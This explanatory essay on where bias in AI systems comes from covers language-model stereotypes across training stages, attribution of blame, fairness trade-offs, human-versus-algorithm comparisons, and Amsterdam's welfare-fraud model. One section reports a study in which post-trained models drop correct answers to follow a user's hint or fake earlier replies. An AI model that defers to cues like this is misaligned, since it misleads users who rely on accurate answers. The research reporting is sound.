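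Yahia and colleagues also studied the internal activity of three small models, including a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the word naming the group in each sentence, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's usual preference. They then restored pieces of the model's internal activity from before the noise. In the post-trained model, pieces from the base model restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own. This suggests that post-training left the mechanism behind the stereotypes mostly intact. It did change the strength of some stereotypes, raising the preference for those about professions by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and lowering it by 8.9% in Meta's Llama 3.2.

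### How much chance and the choice of corpus matter

Yahia and colleagues tested ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' overall scores on the 1,677 pairs spanned just 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for physical appearance spanned 19.44 points. This suggests that an average can hide large differences between models, which matters to developers who might hope to avoid stereotypes by training several models and keeping the best one.

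However, most of that contrast probably comes from the difference in the number of pairs. If ten models chose at random on each pair, their scores would typically span about 4 points on 1,677 pairs and about 18 points on 72. The models did not choose at random, but the calculation shows that stereotypes about appearance need not be especially sensitive to the seed to produce the wider spread. The seeds that scored closest to 50% also differed between the two sets of test sentences, so picking a seed that does well on one set is not a dependable remedy for bias.

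The researchers also compared 25 models that had the same design but different pre-training data. The overall pattern of stereotypes was similar in all 25, and changes to the corpus had inconsistent effects. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of sentences, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the overall score by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

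This comparison had only one model per recipe, and differences of that size are within the range that the ten seeds produced, so some of the apparent effects of the recipes may be chance. The comparison suggests that a developer who switches from one ordinary web corpus to another will get much the same stereotypes. It doesn't show that the corpus is unimportant, because all the recipes drew on similar kinds of text.

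### Biases that base models rarely show

A third kind of bias appears mostly after pre-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that abandon a correct answer because of an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C, a fake earlier reply from the model, or a set of worked examples with wrong answers. Researchers can trace this systematic fault through training as they do other biases, although it is not bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense because it disadvantages no particular group.

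Gupta and colleagues gave base and post-trained models from five families the same questions with and without a cue. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it. Llama's base model flipped 11 times and its post-trained version about 5,950 times. For OLMo 2, the count rose from 280 to about 7,150. OLMo 2's developers had also published the versions in between, so the researchers could trace most of the change to the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from sample answers. Among questions the model could answer without a cue, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after that stage.

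Qwen 2.5 was the exception. Its base model flipped about 5,580 times, compared with about 3,680 for the post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba had used earlier post-trained models to filter the pre-training data and to write some of it. The base model may have learned from those models to follow cues, though the researchers couldn't test this. If so, post-training had indirectly influenced the base model, and comparisons between base and post-trained versions are harder to interpret for any company that trains new models on the output of old ones.

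A cue might also affect a base model's internal activity without changing its output. To check, Gupta and colleagues gave the base model prompts on which the post-trained model had either changed or kept its answer, and tried to tell the two groups apart from the base model's internal activity. Because question difficulty alone could separate the groups, they repeated the test without the cues. Including the cues improved the result by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four model families other than Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The base models therefore had at most a weak internal trace of the cues, which post-training made much stronger.

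Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found that a bias invisible in a base model can still depend on pre-training. They studied 32 cognitive biases, errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. One is anchoring. For example, people tend to choose a higher figure if they are first asked whether someone would allocate more than 74% of a budget.

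The researchers post-trained two base models, OLMo and Google's T5, each on its own set of sample instructions and answers and on the other's, an approach they call cross-tuning. If the instructions determined the biases, models trained on the same instructions would have similar biases. If pre-training determined them, each base model's biases would stay similar when the instructions changed.

The biases depended mostly on the base model. One test measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether believable conclusions affect how a model judges valid arguments. Both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After each was post-trained on its own instructions, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instructions, most of the OLMo models still scored negative and most of the T5 models still scored positive. The direction of the bias therefore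 depended more on the base model than on the instructions, although comparing only the base and finished versions would have suggested that the instructions were responsible.

Across all 32 biases, the effect was real but weak. On a scale where perfectly separate groups score 1 and overlapping ones score near 0, grouping the models by base model scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028, so even the better grouping left a lot of overlap. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training corpus, so the result doesn't show that the text was responsible. The same pattern also appeared in models built on Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had post-trained. None of this tested training on raters' preferences or rewards, which might change biases more than training on sample answers does.

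### Whether the kind of bias explains the disagreement

Models may learn associations between words in pre-training, and learn how to behave towards a user or when to take a side in post-training, which would reconcile these studies. Qwen 2.5 fits this explanation, because its preference for China rose sharply in post-training while its stereotypes changed only modestly. However, the two studies tested models of different sizes.

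In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 at four stages of training to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts didn't specify the workers' gender. The odds that a story was about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on sample answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after training with automatically checked rewards.

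The base model's stereotypes about occupations still persisted. Suppose it wrote about women in 50% of its stories about one occupation and 10% of those about another. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises these figures to 76% and 26%, but the second occupation is still mostly male. A test of the overall share of women would show a large effect of post-training but miss the surviving stereotype, which a comparison between occupations would reveal.

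The researchers had to word the prompt differently for the base model, which can't follow instructions, so part of the first jump may come from the wording. The later increases can't, because the post-trained versions all received the same prompt. These results make it more plausible that post-training also explains why the language models An and colleagues tested gave women's résumés higher scores than similar men's, though the results measure how often models write about women rather than how highly they rate them.

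Gadhia and colleagues found no obvious imbalance in the sample answers that explained the shift. The answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations were linked mainly to men. A developer checking the dataset by counting words would not have predicted the result.

Political opinions fit the division between associations and behaviour less well. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances of models and their training data on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model, though less strongly. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its data was 0.92 for the base model and its main corpus, and 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered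 right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main corpus and by 6.28 to 1 in the first post-training dataset.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on only eight issues, and the stances in three unrelated models' pre-training corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's opinions would therefore match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. But that similarity also weakens Barmettler's argument that agreement between rival companies' models is evidence against pre-training data as the cause. The corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared barely overlapped and still leaned the same way, so companies that train on different text could produce models with similar politics.

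The type of bias therefore explains part of the disagreement. Stereotypes seem to come mainly from pre-training, and a readiness to follow cues mainly from post-training. Political and geopolitical preferences can come from either.

### Whether the tests or the models explain it

The tests differ too. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which works on any language model. But a chatbot can assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence and still not write it, so this method may miss changes that matter to users. Bladon and Bent asked the models to choose, which is closer to how people use chatbots but harder to do with base models.

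Multiple-choice tests can also make a biased model look neutral. In one such test by Yahia and colleagues, the smaller OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters, even after post-training. If the test makers shuffle the answers, a model that always answers A will choose the stereotype about as often as its opposite.

Bladon and Bent reduce this problem by using log-odds. Suppose a model has a preference of +2 for the letter A and +1 for China. If China is answer A, its score is +3. If China is answer B, its score is −1. The average is +1, which recovers the preference for China, even though the model's likelier answer was A both times. This works only if the model has understood the scenario, because a model that ignored it would look neutral. In Gupta and colleagues' study, cues changed many of the answers from Qwen's base model, so it evidently did respond to the content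 of prompts. That makes its neutrality on China more credible, but Itzhak and colleagues' results show why a score near zero can't rule out an influence of pre-training.

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. Bladon and Bent tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and so did Gupta and colleagues. Yahia and colleagues found early and stable stereotypes in both smaller and larger OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters. These findings may not apply to the largest commercial models, because none of the comparisons between base and finished models included them.

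### An experiment that could settle the question

In a decisive experiment, researchers would pre-train models of the same design on different corpora, post-train each with different recipes, and repeat everything with several seeds. They would save a checkpoint after each stage and test it for several kinds of bias, using more than one method. Two corpora, two recipes and three seeds would require six rounds of pre-training and produce 12 finished models. Itzhak and colleagues considered pre-training one model on different corpora, but judged it unrealistically expensive.

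Suppose the experiment measured preference for China in log-odds, and the base models all scored about zero. The finished models might then score as follows:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **If the recipe is responsible** | | |
| Corpus 1 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Corpus 2 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| **If the corpus is responsible** | | |
| Corpus 1 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Corpus 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **If both are necessary** | | |
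| Corpus 1 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| Corpus 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In all three cases, comparing the model trained on corpus 1 before and after recipe 1 would show the same rise, from 0 to +2.9. Bladon and Bent made this comparison for Qwen.

Researchers could already run part of the experiment, because Alibaba has released Qwen's base model and they could post-train it with another developer's published recipe. If the resulting model favoured China, and the same recipe didn't make other models do so, the preference was probably latent in the base model. If the model stayed neutral, Alibaba's post-training would be the likelier cause. Applying Alibaba's recipe to another company's base model would require details that Bladon and Bent say companies don't disclose. To find out which part of post-training matters, they recommend using models like OLMo, whose developers publish every stage, but this would show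 the effects of OLMo's recipe, which may differ from those of a Chinese company's.

Outsiders can't run even the simple comparison on closed commercial models, because they can query only the finished product and have no access to the base model, the checkpoints or the corpus. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs*, they explain that these models' opacity makes it hard to know whether training data caused such differences, and that none of their studies could prove it alone. The companies could run the comparison themselves, and could let outside researchers test their base models without releasing them to the public.

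## How the three explanations combine and what they prove together

Access to every stage of a model's training would show how that one model came to be flawed. Critics usually want to prove something broader, that AI systems in general are unfair or unreliable, and they combine several explanations to do it. Karthikeyan and Boudourides give a compact version in an article about robot rights. They think AI ethics pays too much attention to whether machines might one day deserve rights, and too little to the people whom existing systems harm. Their argument about that harm runs roughly as follows:

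1. Models learn from historical records, which contain discrimination as well as earlier decisions about what to measure and how to sort people into categories.
2. Builders choose the features, the goal and the measure of success. Teams of similar people tend to overlook harm to others, and commercial pressure puts efficiency and profit ahead of fairness.
3. Biased data and biased design reinforce each other.
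4. Many systems are opaque, so the people affected, regulators and even developers struggle to understand or contest the outputs.
5. Therefore the systems are unfair, and the unfairness persists.

Spurious correlations are missing from this version, and someone who accepts the pattern explanation would add them as a further premise.

The premises describe tendencies, so they give reason to expect flaws in AI systems generally but don't show that any particular system is flawed. Karthikeyan and Boudourides add well-known cases, including COMPAS and Amazon's recruiting programs. Those cases show that the harm occurs, but famous failures are a poor sample for estimating how often. The article also doesn't explain how biased data and biased design reinforce each other, and what the argument proves depends on how the causes combine.

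### Rivals, sufficient causes or links in a chain

Researchers sometimes treat the explanations as rivals, so that ruling one out supports the others. In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) studied a model that detects four conditions in chest X-rays. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it found ill patients without raising false alarms. The largest difference between racial groups averaged 8.7 points, compared with 4.1 between age groups and 1.6 between the sexes. Radiologists labeled the X-rays, but they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Mottez and colleagues therefore reasoned that any racial bias was more likely to come from the data or the algorithm than from the radiologists.

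That reasoning works only if radiologists see only the image, and they usually have the patient's records too. Mottez and colleagues also found that eight radiologists disagreed about equally often over white and Asian patients (9.6% and 8.7%), and concluded that errors in the labels were probably not a major cause. But a mistake that all eight make wouldn't show up as disagreement, and the comparison didn't include Black patients. The labels are also part of the data, so a flaw in the data may still be the fault of the people who wrote the labels.

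Each cause might instead be enough to produce the bias on its own. Suppose an employer's records contain prejudiced decisions against women, and a manager has also ordered the engineers to mark down anyone with a career break. Either could keep most women off the shortlist. If the employer cleans the records and the shortlist stays the same, that doesn't show the records were harmless.

The causes might also lead to one another. In the earlier hiring example, the managers' preference for group A created a correlation between club membership and being hired. The model used that correlation, and a test that measured only accuracy missed the problem. If the model had used thousands of features instead of club membership alone, its opacity could have kept the problem hidden.

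These possibilities make different predictions:

| How the causes combine | Evidence for one explanation | Repairing one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Counts against the others | Works only if it is the right one |
| Each is sufficient | Leaves the others open | Changes little while another remains |
| Links in a chain | Leaves the others open, and may support them | Can remove most or all of the bias |

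The causes of the health-cost algorithm's disparity mostly formed a chain, since changing the label removed most of the disparity. Different systems may fit different patterns, so a critic needs to show which one applies.

### When a shortage of examples and a shortcut are the same fault

The data and pattern explanations can also describe a single fault in two ways. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, tries to state when this happens. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest scans, some with a mark that the lung ward adds:

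| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 450 | 50 |
| No pneumonia | 50 | 450 |

Someone looking for shortcuts will notice that 90% of the patients with pneumonia have the mark but only 10% of the others do. Someone looking for gaps in the data will notice that the hospital has nine times as many marked scans of ill patients as of healthy ones. Mehta gives a formula for converting one description into the other. If α is the difference between the two percentages, here 0.8, the corresponding imbalance is

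*r* ≈ [(1 + α) / (1 − α)] × [P(*Y* = 1) / P(*Y* = 0)],

where the last fraction is the ratio of ill to healthy patients. With equal numbers of each, *r* is 1.8 / 0.2 = 9. The formula is exact only if the mark is as common among the ill as it is rare among the healthy. Adding 400 marked scans of healthy patients and 400 unmarked scans of ill ones would remove the correlation and the imbalance together.

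Unequal group sizes alone can make a model fail. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated data with four groups and changed only their proportions. When two of the groups made up 90% of the training data, a model for tabular data had an average accuracy of about 66% across the groups, but its accuracy in the worst group was only about 31%.

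Mehta also makes a more general claim, using the measure

*I*(*Ŷ*; *A* | *Y*),

which is how much an attribute *A* reveals about the model's prediction *Ŷ* once the true label *Y* is known. The attribute can be a patient's race or a mark on a scan. According to Mehta's theorem, if two problems have similar values of this measure, the model's accuracy for the worst-served group will be similar too. The theorem assumes that both problems have the same kind of input, that their examples overlap enough, and that the loss function is smooth, as cross-entropy is. Mehta adds that the equivalence breaks down if the network's design matters more than the data, or if the supposedly spurious feature really does cause the outcome.

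The evidence for this is weak. Mehta compared six pairs of datasets and predicted the difference in worst-group accuracy for each pair to within about half a percentage point. But in three pairs the difference itself was more than 3 points, the paper's own limit for agreement. One pair combined different kinds of input, photographs of celebrities and a table of people's incomes. Mehta reports a difference of 3.7 points for that pair, but elsewhere the paper gives worst-group accuracies of 47.2% and 71.2% after ordinary training, a difference of 24 points.

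The theorem also needs further conditions. A model that is always right and one that guesses at random differ greatly in accuracy, but both score zero on the measure because neither treats the groups differently.

The conversion formula, which doesn't depend on the theorem, is enough to show that critics can count one fault twice. In the hospital example, "too few marked scans of healthy patients" and "a spurious correlation with the mark" are not independent reasons to distrust the model. But Mehta's measure doesn't capture everything critics mean by biased data. It compares predictions with the recorded labels, so a model that copied prejudiced managers perfectly would score zero.

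The table also doesn't show whether a model will rely on the mark, because, as Hooker argued, that depends on the training as well as the data.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that several different mixtures of groups can be optimal, including some far from balanced, so the equivalence also doesn't mean that builders should always balance their data. The paper's method for choosing a mixture can do better than moving towards equal group sizes.

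### Why shares of blame depend on the order of repair

People often ask how much of a system's bias comes from the data and how much from the builders. If the causes interact, the question may have no single answer. Suppose the hiring model gives group A an average score 0.256 higher than group B, as in the example with the club. A fairness check before release would lead the builders to reduce the gap to 0.05:

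| | No fairness check | Fairness check |
|---|---|---|
| Biased records | 0.256 | 0.05 |
| Clean records | 0 | 0 |

How much of the gap each cause seems to explain depends on which one the company fixes first, even though it starts and finishes with the same models either way. If it cleans its records first, the gap falls from 0.256 to 0 and adding the check achieves nothing more, so the data seem responsible for the whole gap. If it adds the check first, the gap falls by 0.206 and cleaning the records removes only the last 0.05, so the missing check seems responsible for 80% of the gap.

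*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes this problem in forecasting. Analysts can replace an old forecast's inputs with the new ones, one by one, and record how much each replacement changes the result. The changes always add up to the full difference between the two forecasts, but each input's share can depend heavily on the order of replacement.

One solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. In the hiring example, the share for the data is (0.256 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.153, and the share for the missing check is (0 + 0.206) / 2 = 0.103. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) recommends this method because it is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole, causes with equal effects have equal shares, a cause with no effect has a share of zero, and when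 two problems are combined, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the separate problems.

The Shapley value removes the arbitrary choice of order, but it doesn't predict how much a repair will reduce the gap. The data's share of the gap is 0.153, but cleaning the records would reduce the gap by 0.256 or 0.05, depending on whether the company already checks for fairness.

The shares also depend on which causes someone lists. Suppose a different training method could stop the model from using the club and so remove the gap by itself. Adding the training method to the list lowers the data's share from 0.153 to about 0.094, or from 60% to 37% of the gap, although the records haven't changed.

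Assigning percentages of blame makes sense when the effects add up. If better data always removed 0.12 of a 0.20 gap and a check always removed the other 0.08, the split would be 60 to 40 whichever came first. When the causes form a chain, repairing any one link may remove the whole gap, so each could be assigned 100% of the blame. If either of two causes is enough to produce the gap on its own, repairing just one removes nothing, and by the same reasoning neither is to blame.

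### From possible bias to actual bias

Fazelpour and Danks describe how bias can enter at every stage, from the choice of goal to the use of the finished model. For example, a university that wants to help students with low grades might buy a model that predicts who will drop out. Its staff might not notice the difference if the supplier says only that the model predicts "student success". This is a good reason to ask what the model predicts, but it doesn't show that any university has made the mistake.

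Suppose bias has a 20% chance of entering at each of six stages, independently of the others. The chance that it enters at one or more stages is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. That is high enough to justify testing every system before use, but about a quarter of the systems would have no such bias. In practice, the cancer models that Kun-Hsing Yu's team tested showed gaps between demographic groups in only a minority of diagnostic tasks, although bias could have entered all of them in the same ways.

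The risk of bias at every stage doesn't prove that no system can be fair, because builders may be able to avoid that bias. Karthikeyan and Boudourides have a better argument, based on proofs that no system can meet every common definition of fairness at once. They conclude that technical solutions alone can't resolve algorithmic bias.

Consider a model that predicts which borrowers will default. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people will default, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 will. In both groups, the model correctly flags 80% of the people who will default and wrongly flags 20% of those who won't:

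| | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Group B | 160 | 160 | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable for someone in group B. If the lender adjusts the model until a flag is equally reliable for both groups, the error rates will differ. The lender could avoid this conflict only if the model were perfect or both groups defaulted at the same rate.

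This proves that someone has to choose between definitions of fairness, but not that every choice is unfair. A lender might have good reasons to care more about wrongly refusing people than about what a flag means. Fazelpour and Danks point out that results like this may apply to any structured decision process, whether human or machine. A loan officer who made the same errors would face the same conflict.

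### Comparing flawed systems with flawed people

Even a clearly biased system may be better than the people it replaces, so Fazelpour and Danks consider it "much too quick" to reject algorithms because of their biases. According to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), it matters whether one compares algorithms with real human decisions or with a world free of discrimination. Researchers have compared algorithms with human decisions in several fields, with mixed results.

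Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared three board-certified radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. On 666 X-rays from California, CheXzero detected three conditions at least about as well as the radiologists. But for all three conditions, the share of ill patients missed differed more between demographic groups for the model than for the radiologists, especially between white men and Black women.

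The size of the difference is uncertain. About 5% of the images in the full Californian collection are of Black patients. If the test sample had the same proportion, it included only about 36 such images, and many of those patients would not have had the condition. One or two more missed cases could have changed the gap considerably. The reported *p*-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, suggest far more certainty than so few images can provide. They probably come from treating 1,000 resamples of the same images as separate observations.

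The researchers also averaged the three radiologists' results. If one radiologist missed more women and another missed more men, the average could look fair even though neither radiologist was. But the researchers also report larger gaps for the model on a second set of X-rays, from Vietnam, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

The model's threshold may account for some of the gap. Yang and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, chosen to best balance missed cases and false alarms overall. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 other X-ray models at two hospitals and found no statistically significant difference between racial groups in how well any model ranked ill patients above healthy ones. At a shared threshold, however, false-alarm rates differed significantly between groups in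 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition.

This can happen when a model gives everyone in one group slightly higher scores, whether they are ill or healthy. The same threshold then produces more false alarms in that group and more missed cases in the other. A hospital could change this without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test CheXzero or try such a remedy, so this is only a possible explanation for the radiologists' advantage.

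In a hiring experiment, the algorithm predicted better than people did. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool each scored the recorded interviews of about 1,000 applicants. The top tenth chosen by each looked quite different:

| | All interviewed applicants | Recruiters' top 10% | AI tool's top 10% |
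|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented racial minorities | 32% | 30.0% | 42.0% |

The recruiters' shortlist was closer to the mix of applicants. The AI tool's list was fairer only if the women and minority applicants it favoured were better candidates than the recruiters thought.

To compare the quality of the scores, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2-percentage-point higher chance of having found a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. When both scores were included in the same calculation, the figures were 6.8 and 0.9. The tool therefore predicted who would find a new job or role better than the recruiters did, but not well, since its scores alone accounted for only 2% of the variation. Finding a job also depends on other employers,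 who may be biased.

The tool had learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, so under a simple version of the data explanation, it should have judged people much as recruiters do. Its judgments may have differed from the recruiters' because it used only transcripts, while they could hear the applicants and often see them. The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day, and their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first.

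Replacing the whole process could still have disadvantaged women. Of the applicants invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live one. The completion rate for recorded interviews was 5.1 percentage points lower among women than men. Telling applicants that an AI would evaluate them made little difference, so the format was probably the main deterrent. An employer that compared only the two sets of scores would miss the women who had already dropped out.

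Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found a different result at Denmark's largest job portal. They divided the rate at which women reached a list of candidates by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters searched by themselves, 0.699 for the algorithm's top recommendations, and 0.854 when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched further. But recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, so differences between vacancies may explain part of the improvement.

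Combining human judgement with an algorithm also worked well in child protection. Without an algorithm, staff selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than other children. *Better Together?* (2025) found smaller disparities when staff had an algorithm's advice, and estimated that following the algorithm automatically would have widened the disparities again. But human judgement does not always help. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research in which judges' discretion increased racial disparities in pretrial detention.

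Showing that a flawed system is also worse than people therefore requires a direct comparison for each use. The comparison should also include people working with the algorithm, since many systems advise someone who makes the final decision.

### Whether anything could refute the argument

A critic can combine the three explanations in a way that never requires accepting that a system is fair. If a company shows that its training data are representative, the critic can respond that the builders chose a harmful goal. If the company defends the goal, the critic can suspect that the system learned a shortcut, and if nobody finds one, the critic can say that the system is too opaque for anyone to find it.

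Switching explanations is reasonable if the new one makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested X-ray models whose image-processing part had learned from equal numbers of patients of different races, and the gaps at the shared threshold remained. This is evidence against one version of the data explanation, but the test was partial because only one part of the models' training was balanced. Someone who now blames the threshold is blaming a decision by the builders instead of the data. If they are right, setting separate thresholds would reduce the gaps, which a hospital could check.

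Specific claims can fail such tests, as the claim about engineers' implicit bias did in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment. That doesn't refute the general argument, which is only that some cause or other is usually at work.

A test of a particular system's results can refute the conclusion that it is biased. The testers would have to state in advance which groups and errors they will compare and how large a gap would count as unfair, then check the results for enough people where the system is in use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 25%, they would need about 1,100 people in each group whose outcomes could reveal the error, so finding no clear gap among 50 people would prove very little.

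Such a test can be run even on an opaque system. If the gap is reliably below the limit, the system is fair by that standard for those groups and that use, no matter how many ways bias could have entered. A critic could still ask for tests of other groups or uses, but couldn't treat the lack of those tests as evidence of bias.

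## What happens when each cause is repaired

If an explanation of a flaw is right, removing the supposed cause should reduce the flaw, unless another cause is enough to produce it. Repairs can therefore test explanations. For example, changing the label in the health-cost algorithm removed most of its disparity, while repairs to X-ray models often failed at other hospitals. But a repair can also work without removing the cause, as when subtracting two kilograms corrects the bathroom scale's reading without fixing its spring.

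### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to repair several causes in one system. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, a choice caseworkers had made until then. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and according to the city's figures, more than half of their investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing.

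Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions Amsterdam took. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model that keeps the effect of each feature separate, like the one Caruana and colleagues used on pneumonia patients. The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes. The city consulted its data protection officer, the firm Deloitte and a council of benefit recipients and advocates. This council persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop.

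The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, examined the code and had the city run further tests on its records. Their results for the original model show how much depends on the measure of fairness:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
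| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations. The model disadvantaged non-Dutch people by that measure, but Dutch people by the last one.

The city's measure can also hide a disadvantage. The table implies that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this sample and 53% of the Dutch ones needed no investigation. If the city had reduced wrong flags to 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, the same as for the Dutch, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged (13.7 / 40.3), compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

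The city first tested the model under realistic conditions on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, so the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the past investigations covered 500 people with a Western nationality and 500 without, and 200 of the first group and 300 of the second had needed investigation. If each of the 200 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 300 as 0.83, both totals become 250. Among those who hadn't needed investigation, the 300 people with a Western nationality count as 0.83 each and the 200 without as 1.25, so those totals also become 250. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether someone needed investigation.

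After this repair, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong, and that the gap between parents and other applicants had grown. The city went ahead, and from June to August 2023 it used the model on live applications, nearly 1,600 of them in all. The direction of the bias changed:

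| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

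### Which explanation survives in Amsterdam

People could read the model, and the city let outsiders inspect it, so opacity did not cause this failure. Transparency made the bias easier to investigate but didn't prevent it.

Biased data could still explain the model's bias, but not in the simplest way. Sennay Ghebreab, a scientist whose laboratory advised the city, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model might learn that the group commits more fraud. The caseworkers did make uneven mistakes, but they wrongly flagged Dutch people more often, while the original model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people more often.

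One possible reason is that the model learned only from people already selected for investigation. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group have made serious errors. Caseworkers catch 40 of those 50 in each group, but also send 40 blameless Dutch applicants and 20 blameless non-Dutch ones to investigators, who clear them. In the records, investigations were justified for 40 of 80 Dutch people (50%) and 40 of 60 non-Dutch people (67%). A model trained on these records will rate non-Dutch applicants as riskier, even though both groups have the same error rate and the caseworkers were biased against Dutch applicants. This hypothesis fits the direction of both biases, but checking it would require a random sample of applications that caseworkers had passed.

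Overcorrection might explain why the nationality bias reversed, but it can't easily explain why the sex bias did. The city had not tried to correct the sex bias, and men were still at a disadvantage after reweighting. Distribution shift between the two tests is a plausible cause, because the applicants were different people from a different year and the judgement about who "needed" investigation was partly subjective.

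Chance is another possible explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women were wrongly flagged. A difference at least that large would arise about one time in seven even if the model treated both sexes alike. The same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of bias if wrong flags were more common. Either way, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was right that the city could not say definitely that the model wasn't discriminating.

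The excess of flags has a simpler explanation. More than half of the training records were marked as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Suppose the model was accurate for a population split half and half, and 7% of real applicants needed investigation. The threshold was a score of 0.56, which means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training population. Among real applicants, the odds would be

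1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096,

or a probability of about 9%. The model would therefore flag many people with little reason. Lighthouse Reports point out that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, though that would not necessarily have removed the bias.

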